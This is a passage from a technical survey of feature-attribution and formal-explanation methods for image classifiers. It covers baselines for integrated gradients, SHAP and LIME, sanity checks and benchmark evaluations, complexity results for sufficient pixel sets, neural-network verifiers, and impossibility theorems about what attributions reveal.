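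Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of everything, and for photographs they suggest plain black. Software creates a series of images between the baseline and the photograph, computes the gradient at each, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline:

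$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Between 20 and 300 images are usually enough. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which lets users check the calculation.

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the input's score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. With baseline 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0. Both scores are right, because the baseline works like Peter Lipton's foil. The input explains why the output is 1 rather than what it would be for an input of 0, but an input of 1 gives the same output, so that comparison leaves nothing to explain.

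For photographs, nobody knows which comparison the viewer has in mind. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, so the map of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that a baseline of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour. In the paper's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would get no credit for a prediction that the patient is in danger.

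Other baselines have other faults. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, since smooth areas barely change when blurred. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. The image that differs most from the photograph avoids both problems but still contains a lot of information about it. Averaging over many baselines makes the map less dependent on any one, but someone still has to choose which to include. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its test results over black, mean-colour and blurred images, which makes the result steadier but does not show which baseline is right.

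### Sharing the credit

Game theorists faced a similar problem when they asked how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Their best-known answer, the Shapley value, lets the members join one at a time and credits each with the change in earnings when they join. It then averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of attribution methods called SHAP on this idea. If $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are present, then input $i$ gets

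$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation needs all $2^n$ combinations, about $10^{15}$ for a photograph divided into only 50 regions, so software usually samples some of them. The calculation also needs a value of $v(S)$ for each combination, but most classifiers can't run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over all ways of filling in the missing inputs, given the ones present. To make this practical, they suggest treating the inputs as independent, but neighbouring pixels plainly depend on each other.

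Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide up the whole difference in output from the baseline, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with both baselines at 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller value at every step on the path from the baseline and so sets the output. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also gave mathematical reasons for preferring integrated gradients, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims by Sundararajan and colleagues that it was the only suitable method.

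### Fitting a simple model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the network near one photograph with a model that people can read. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random choice of superpixels greyed out, and run the classifier on each.
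3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum, using no more than a set number of superpixels, that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is a masked copy, $z'$ lists its visible superpixels, $f$ is the classifier's output, $g$ is the simple model and $D$ is the distance from the original photograph $x$. The fitted weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues limited theirs to ten superpixels for Google's Inception network, because nobody can take in thousands of weights. They warn that if the network is far from linear even near the photograph, there may be no faithful weighted sum to find. Users can at least measure how badly the fit misses.

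The distance weighting is also a choice. Lundberg and Lee found one weighting that makes the fitted weights equal the Shapley values, but LIME uses a different one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that the two weightings divide the credit for nonlinear effects in noticeably different ways.

### "Or" and "and" get the same scores

Suppose two classifiers output 1 for "elephant" and 0 otherwise, and both depend only on the trunk (A) and the ears (B). The first outputs 1 if either region is present, and the second only if both are.

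| Rule | Neither visible | Only A | Only B | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Under "or", A raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. Under "and", A raises it by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second. A's average contribution is one half in both cases, so the two maps are identical. Yet masking the trunk leaves the label unchanged under "or" and removes it under "and". A person therefore can't find out from these scores what would have altered the label.

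Other methods don't reliably do better. The rules can be written as the smooth functions $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for "or" and $x_1x_2$ for "and", and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 again gives one half to each input. LIME also assigns one half to each region under both rules if all four masked versions count equally. If the versions closest to the full photograph count more, the weights move towards 0 for "or" and towards 1 for "and". These weights better reflect what happens when one region disappears, but under "or" they make it look as if neither region matters much, even though the label needs at least one of them.

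A heatmap gives each region one score, which cannot show how the network combines regions to reach a decision. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that a network uses. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that for a significant number of images, any one of several combinations of regions is enough for a confident label. A single heatmap does not show that these are alternatives, so the paper proposes showing the combinations together as a graph. In user tests, these graphs helped people understand a network's decisions better than ordinary heatmaps did, but took longer to read.

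### Pictures the network was never trained on

Shapley values and LIME depend on how the classifier responds to photographs with pieces missing. The classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, which does not directly constrain its output for these altered ones. If the score for "elephant" falls when software covers an elephant's ear with a grey polygon, the ear may have been important, or the network may have treated the polygon's sharp edges and colour as evidence for something else.

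Even a blank image is rarely neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran networks on images containing only the baseline, and for most baselines the network confidently predicted some label. Integrated gradients also uses such images, since its path starts at the baseline and passes through unnaturally faint versions of the photograph.

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) tried a more natural filling, replacing small patches with values that were likely given the surrounding pixels. Their maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with patches copied from other photographs. But likely values restore some of the information the researcher wanted to remove. If the pixels around a patch of grey skin make more grey skin likely, replacing the patch changes little, and it gets a low score even if the network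 relies on skin.

Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in every common baseline they measured. Baselines that removed more information, judged by how much the network's scores shrank, also produced images less like the network's usual inputs. Filling the gaps with a separate image-generating model did not solve the problem. They proposed a baseline designed for each network, an image that makes all the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer zero, and reported a better compromise, but the trade-off remained.

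The choice of filling also affects the tests researchers use to compare attribution methods. In a deletion test, software replaces pixels with the filling, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records how fast the label's score falls. Researchers treat a faster fall as a sign of a more faithful map. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the filling.

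They also proved that this happens even with linear models, where people can read every weight. If removing a value means setting it to zero, the score changes by $w_i x_i$, and the best maps multiply the gradient by the input, as integrated gradients does with a black baseline. If removal means adding random noise, the score of the same classifier changes by $w_i$ times the noise, and the plain gradient is best.

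An insertion test runs in the other direction, from a blank image to the full photograph. Its rankings were much more stable in the same study. But about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still unlike a photograph, so the stability may be weak evidence of how the network treats real photographs.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues changed the network instead of masking parts of the image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

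For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed in the same way. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original signs almost at once. The usual heatmap leaves out the signs, so a person looking at it would not have noticed this change.

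Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise digits. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces very similar pictures.

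The bird remains visible in integrated gradients maps because the formula multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and with a black baseline that difference is the photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, and the maps then changed when the weights were randomized. But without it the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, which was one of the main reasons to use the method. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent the decision.

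### Retraining and invisible changes

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar, masked images. They removed the pixels that an attribution method scored highest and trained a new network on the altered images, so that it was used to the gaps. If the method had found the important pixels, accuracy should fall more than it does after random removal. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), several methods did about as well as a random ranking, and later work showed that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort such results.

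Another weakness of retraining is that the new network can learn to use whatever pixels are left. Carter and colleagues' networks reached over 50% accuracy from a random 5% of the pixels. The test therefore measures which pixels contain information found nowhere else in the image, so it can miss pixels that the original network relied on but a new one doesn't need.

Imperceptible changes to an image can also alter its map, according to studies cited by both Adebayo and colleagues and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Most of this work concerned gradient methods, so Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied methods that remove parts of the input.

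An unstable map is hard to trust, but it isn't necessarily unfaithful. A tiny change can move the photograph onto another linear piece of the network, where the gradient really is different. Stability doesn't prove that a map is good either, since an edge detector's output is also stable.

### Evaluations from 2026

Most of the classic tests used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, most of them transformers, using the same data and settings. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, traces how much each patch contributes to the others through the layers. Its maps were stable but poor at locating the object. Grad-CAM and its relatives were less stable on transformers in which every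 patch can influence every other.

These methods still scored highest on most networks when the test was whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead of boxes and found that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy. One of their measures of faithfulness barely distinguished the methods.

A test of location also assumes that the network uses the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can mark where a target is but not what the network relied on. If a classifier recognises an aeroplane by the blue border around it, a faithful map will highlight the border and fail the test.

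Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations*, dealt with this by controlling what the networks could learn. They made three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer predicted the animal.

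The team then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. All five produced maps that resembled the output of an edge detector and strongly highlighted the watermark, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much of a map's total attribution fell in the watermark's area, but whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%.

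Part of this highlighting may be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks had a slightly lower AUC on images that contained them (0.85 to 0.87, versus 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs. The networks trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal are a better comparison, because their AUC stayed at about 0.89 on all the test sets. But even these networks may have had to detect the watermark to discount it. The researchers also dropped the signs of the scores, which might have contained some of the missing information.

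One of the five methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the copyright tag that the horse classifier relied on. A bright spot over a tag is evidently weak evidence that a classifier learned to use it. The edited photographs remain the stronger evidence in the horse classifier's case.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that heatmaps failed for networks that detect AI-generated pictures, but it limits this conclusion to that task. It cites comparisons on photographs of objects in which several methods did better than random maps. Random maps are a useful minimum baseline, but a fairer one would be a map that always highlights the centre, where photographers tend to put the object.

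### Smoother networks and larger pieces

Some researchers blame the networks more than the maps. If a network's score depends on thousands of tiny, scattered effects, a faithful map has to look scattered. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples and found that its weights became much more localised and easier to interpret. The link Fel found between robustness and humanlike explanations applies especially to 1-Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a change too small to see can't move the output far.

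This approach is promising for someone about to train a classifier, but it does not explain one already in use, because the smoother network is a different function and makes its decisions differently. SmoothGrad, a technique that takes less computation, leaves the network unchanged and averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph. The map looks cleaner, but it describes the network's average behaviour on the noisy copies, which can differ from its behaviour on the original photograph.

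The other common response is to score patches instead of single pixels. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded the effect on the output. Zintgraf and colleagues compared patch sizes. They were surprised that removing even one pixel had a measurable effect, but they could not make sense of which pixels counted for the label and which against. The maps were readable with patches of 10 × 10 pixels but blurred with much larger ones. Pixels removed together can have an effect that none of them has alone, so the maps for large patches were not just averages of the maps for small ones.

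Patches can also help answer contrastive questions, such as why a network chose one kind of elephant over another. For a photograph of an elephant, AlexNet's three highest-scoring labels were all kinds of elephant. Maps of the three raw scores looked similar because the three kinds share most of their features. Maps of the probabilities, which depend on how each label's score compares with the others, differed mainly at the ears. This difference comes close to answering the question, although Zintgraf and colleagues judged the maps by eye.

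Scoring regions instead of single pixels requires someone to choose the regions. A superpixel that contains an ear and some dry grass gets one score for both. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) describes XRAI, which adds up pixel scores within segments of the image. This reduces the effect of stray high values, but any error in the segments carries over into the region scores.

*ShapBPT* (2026) computes Shapley values for regions that follow the contents of the image. One of its experiments uses an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the quirks of a real network can't affect the result. On 574 photographs, regions fitted to the image gave better maps than regions made by straight cuts, for the same number of model runs. This test favours fitted regions, because only the object affects the output and fitted regions tend to follow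 its outline. A real network may rely on a strip of sky along the edge of a wing, which no sensible segmentation would treat as one region.

Some decisions depend on the whole image rather than on any one region. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out superpixels can't explain its decision, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

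## What can be proved about the cost and the content of explanations

Naming a set of pixels avoids some of the problems with scoring each pixel separately, because people can test whether the set is sufficient for the classifier's decision. But finding a good set can take an enormous amount of computation, and even an exactly computed explanation may reveal little about the classifier. Researchers have proved theorems about both difficulties.

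### Too many sets to try

Nobody can test all $2^{50{,}176}$ sets of pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. If a vision transformer divides the photograph into 196 patches, there are still $2^{196}$ sets of patches, or about $10^{59}$. About $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ of these contain exactly ten patches, and a computer that labels 1,000 images a second would need 580,000 years to test them all.

One test per set of patches is enough only if every masked patch always gets the same filling, such as black. A stricter definition requires the label to stay the same whatever the rest of the image contains. With ten patches fixed, the other 186 contain 142,848 input values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of ways to fill them has about 344,000 digits.

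A large number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard by itself. Navigation software finds the shortest route across a city without trying every route. Complexity theorists study which problems allow such shortcuts, and they sort problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. Four classes are important for explanations:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
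- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP.
- $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?"
- $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against most responses?"

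Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Deciding whether changing at most $k$ pixels can alter the label is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed altered image by running the classifier on it. Deciding whether some set of at most $k$ pixels keeps the label however the other pixels are filled in is in $\Sigma_2^P$. One filling that changes the label is enough to rule out a set, but confirming that a set works requires showing that no such filling exists.

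### Small sets are hard to find

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise what Barceló and colleagues proved about these questions in 2020:

| | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |
| Smallest set whose change alters the label | polynomial time | NP-hard |

Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about single input values that many people consider one of the most readable kinds of classifier. The values on the path that an input takes through the tree are always a sufficient set, and an algorithm can quickly drop the ones it doesn't need until no more can be dropped. But a completely different set might be smaller than the one that remains.

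Hardness proofs translate one problem into another. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) points out that a ReLU network can imitate any circuit of logic gates of comparable size. A network can therefore encode a logic puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a fast method for finding the smallest explanation would also solve the puzzle.

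Wäldchen and colleagues also object to the demand that the label survive every possible filling. A small adversarial patch can often change a classifier's label, so a set that rules this out has to cover much of the photograph, however small the object is. They propose to accept a set $S$ if random fillings keep the label with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_y\big[\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta$$

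Here $x$ is the input, $\Phi$ is a classifier with two labels, and $y$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on $S$. In their example, the classifier outputs 1 if a string of eight bits contains three zeros in a row, and the input is 01000010. Counting the possible strings gives these probabilities:

| Positions kept | Probability that the output is still 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 2 (a one) | 31% |
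| 4 and 5 (both zeros) | 75% |
| 3, 4 and 5 (all zeros) | 100% |

Two bits are enough for $\delta = 0.75$, while a guarantee takes three. But keeping only the bit at position 2 makes the output 1 less likely than keeping no bits. An algorithm that drops one bit at a time therefore can't rely on the probability falling with each step, and it may stop at a set that still contains a smaller acceptable one. This makes the relaxed problem harder in one respect for decision trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding an acceptable set that contains no smaller acceptable set is easy under the strict definition but NP-hard under the probabilistic one.

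Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for any fixed $\delta$ between 0 and 1, deciding whether an acceptable set of at most $k$ inputs exists is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. Part of the difficulty comes from computing the probability exactly. If a small error is tolerable, the probability can instead be estimated by random sampling, and 10,000 random fillings usually give an estimate within one percentage point, but searching through the possible sets is still hard.

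Finding a set that is nearly the smallest is hard too. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ is any number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 50,176 pixels, this factor is about 17,000. The whole image is always an acceptable set and is at most $d$ times too large, so the best possible guarantee is little better than that of returning the whole image.

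*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves a similar result for counterfactuals. The paper scores a counterfactual by how far the network's output is from the desired one and how much of the input is changed. For networks with yes-or-no inputs and a single hidden layer, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best, again unless P equals NP.

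### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems are about the worst case. They show that any fast algorithm would fail on some networks and inputs, but these might all be networks built to encode logic puzzles. No theorem above shows that a ResNet-50 trained on photographs is one of the hard cases. The theorems also describe how computing time grows with input size, which doesn't determine the time for images of one fixed size.

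Artelt and colleagues note that most of the results assume inputs that take only a few separate values, and that researchers have hardly explored the continuous case. They add that methods without guarantees often find useful explanations, and suggest that researchers should study average cases and stop insisting on the best explanation. For someone who wants to know whether a classifier relied on a copyright tag, a sufficient set of pixels is good enough even if it includes a few more than necessary.

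The difficulty also depends on whether the explanation is for one example or for an average over many. Bassan and colleagues studied sets of input positions that determine the label well on average over a fixed collection of inputs. Keeping one more position can make the label of a particular example less certain, as in the eight-bit string, but it never makes the label less certain on average. Even for a neural network, an algorithm can therefore find in polynomial time a set that would no longer determine the label well enough if any position were removed.

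This result is of limited use for photographs. An elephant can stand anywhere in the picture, so no small set of positions works for every image. In a finite collection, the values of a few pixels will often identify a single photograph, and those pixels then count as sufficient even if they show nothing relevant.

### How a verifier proves that a set is sufficient

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network gives the same label to every image in some region. To keep the region manageable, researchers usually limit how far the pixels outside the explanation can move. If $f$ returns the label, $S$ is the explanation and $\varepsilon$ is the limit, the verifier has to prove that

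$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_S = x_S \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \notin S.$$

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, demonstrate the basic method on a toy network with two labels and three inputs, whose values are 0, 1 and 1. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Similar ranges for the other neurons give a score of 15 to 22 for the first label and 46 to 55 for the second. These few lines of arithmetic prove that the second label wins for every value of the first input between 0 and 1.

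In larger networks the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0, but the two ranges alone only show that it lies between −1 and 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer until the ranges of the scores overlap, and then the calculation proves nothing.

Verifiers therefore split the problem into cases. Only ReLU neurons whose input could be either positive or negative may need splitting. The program considers the two cases separately, because the neuron is linear in each and the ranges become narrower. If the ranges are still too wide, it splits another neuron. This procedure, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer given unlimited time, but splitting 100 neurons can produce up to $2^{100}$ cases. The program also searches the region for an image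 that gets a different label. In practice, each run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

To find an explanation, the software starts with all the pixels in the set of fixed pixels and tries to release them one by one. Each time, the verifier checks whether the label must stay the same when the values of the new pixel and all those already released can change by up to $\varepsilon$. If it proves this, the pixel stays free, and otherwise the pixel goes back into the set. If no run times out, the final set contains no pixel that could be left out, because a pixel that fails the test early would also fail later. Releasing more pixels only adds images that must keep the label.

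This kind of set avoids the problem with the ladybug photograph, whose label changed when a few more of its pixels became visible. The proof covers every combination of changes to the free pixels, as long as each change stays within the limit.

### About an hour per image

Releasing pixels one at a time takes 784 verifier runs for a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduced FaVeX, which needs fewer and shorter runs. FaVeX tries to release many pixels at once and divides the group if the proof fails. It can reuse the case splits from the previous run. It also looks for counterexamples near the altered image that came closest to changing the label in that run, varying only the newly released pixels. On small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than the better of two earlier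 methods.

De Palma and colleagues also changed what happens after a timeout. Under the older definition, a pixel went back into the explanation whenever the verifier ran out of time, so the explanation mixed pixels that mattered with pixels the verifier could not decide. FaVeX keeps undecided pixels separate and lets their values change in later runs, which makes the region larger and counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, each MNIST image took about four hours under the older definition, with no counterexamples found, and 74 minutes under the new one, with counterexamples found for 207 pixels on average.

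The table gives average results on MNIST. The two smallest networks used the older definition and the other two the new one.

| Network | ReLU neurons (roughly) | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
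| 7-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three images. For the same type of network on three CIFAR-10 photographs, computing the explanations took 109 minutes per image, and they contained an average of 733 of the 1,024 pixels. Sets this large are poor summaries. The pixels with counterexamples are more informative, and for one digit they traced a recognisable change into another digit.

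The proof applies only to changes within the limit, which for the CIFAR-10 photographs was 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. Such an explanation could entirely omit a copyright tag even if the classifier depended on it, because cutting out the tag changes its pixels by much more than 6%.

The convolutional networks that De Palma and colleagues tested had also been trained in a way that makes them robust and easier to verify, unlike an ordinary ResNet-50. ResNet-50 computes about 11.1 million intermediate numbers per photograph, nearly 50 times the number of ReLU neurons in the largest network tested, and its images have 64 times as many pixels as MNIST digits. FaVeX works on ReLU networks, and extending it to other designs would require better verifiers.

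Verifying a smaller network can save time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the error this causes, so the small network outputs ranges certain to contain the original scores. A set that is sufficient for the small network is therefore also sufficient for the original one. The sets start out too large and shrink as the software restores more neurons.

Faster tools don't prove that their sets are sufficient. ReX tests its sets with one particular filling, and other tools try random changes. If 1,000 random fillings all keep the label, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of random fillings would change it. But the fillings that change the label can be extremely rare and still easy to find deliberately, like the tiny shifts that all push a linear classifier's score the same way. Random sampling would almost never produce such a combination,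 but a verifier has to rule it out. When Bassan and colleagues compared their method with heuristic ones, most of the heuristic sets were not sufficient.

A person worried about deliberate attacks needs the proof, but someone concerned only with how ordinary variation affects the classifier could reasonably use samples that resemble the images it will classify.

### Exact attributions can leave a person guessing

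More computing power would not solve every problem with explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a person has exact attribution scores and examines what the person can infer from them.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

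Suppose that the person wants to know how the output changes when one input value moves by up to $\delta$ and the others stay the same. There are two hypotheses, for instance that the output stays constant or that it rises. The person can use any rule to choose between them, as long as the rule depends only on the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

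$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1 without any scores.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline includes input values outside the small interval that the person is asking about. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is already almost black. Second, the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within the interval and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can behave this way.

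The reason is easiest to see with a single pixel. Suppose its brightness is 0.6, the baseline is 0, and the model is one of these three:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.6 | Score of the pixel | Effect of a slightly brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | output rises |
| $\min(x,\ 0.3)$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |
| $\min(2x,\ 0.9 - x)$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | output falls |

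Completeness forces the score to equal the difference between the outputs at 0.6 and 0, which is the same for all three models. The score therefore can't show what a model outputs just above or below 0.6. Linearity extends the argument to a whole image, because the pixel must get the same score in a network that uses only that pixel as in the one-pixel model.

The "or" and "and" rules for trunks and ears are one pair of classifiers with identical maps. Under this theorem's assumptions, such a pair exists for any two hypotheses about how the output responds to a small change. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the input raises the output, and a score of zero on a watermark doesn't guarantee that the output doesn't depend on it.

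A worst-case theorem only rules out a guarantee, but the scores could still be a good guide to the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For one simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score did not match the sign of the curve's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images. For 20 test images per collection, they sampled 10 pixels, changed each pixel in small steps by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the output. They then checked how well the pixel's score predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On ordinary tabular data, such as credit records, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks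 were simpler.

This was a demanding test for images, because a single pixel usually has very little effect on the output. People also rarely ask about single pixels. The plain gradient is guaranteed to describe the effect of a small enough change correctly, but a change of 10% of the range was evidently too large for these networks.

A different limit applies to rankings of inputs by their overall importance across a dataset. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once include them all, reflect each model accurately and stay the same after retraining.

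### Measuring what an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a specific question about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, instead define what it means for an explanation to provide any information at all. The person starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the classifier could be. The prediction for an input $x_0$ narrows this class to the functions that give the same output at $x_0$, and the explanation narrows it again to those that would also get the same explanation:

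$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Here $f$ is the actual classifier and $E$ is the explanation method. An explanation is trivial if it rules out no functions. "The network answered 'elephant' because 'elephant' had the highest score" is perfectly faithful but trivial. Any explanation invented without examining the classifier is also trivial.

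Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because those left might still be able to do almost anything. Günther and colleagues therefore measure the flexibility of a class by its Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

To calculate the complexity $R_n$ of a class of functions, one draws $n$ random inputs $x_i$, flips a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the class that best matches these labels. The complexity is the average quality of this match. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a class with a single function has 0. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

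A gradient is very informative if the person already knows that the classifier is linear, because the output and the gradient at one point then determine the whole function, and the complexity drops to 0. If the classifier could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because it restricts the function only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of $x_0$. Outside that neighbourhood, the function can still match every coin flip. Even a linear function with tiny, steep ripples has this problem, because its gradient at a point may describe only the ripple.

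Günther and colleagues proved similar results for other methods. They use "anchor" to mean a rule that marks out a region in which all or most inputs get the same label.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited, slowly changing gradients |
| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
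| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | decision trees of any depth |
| Some input with another label | all continuous functions | decision trees of limited depth |
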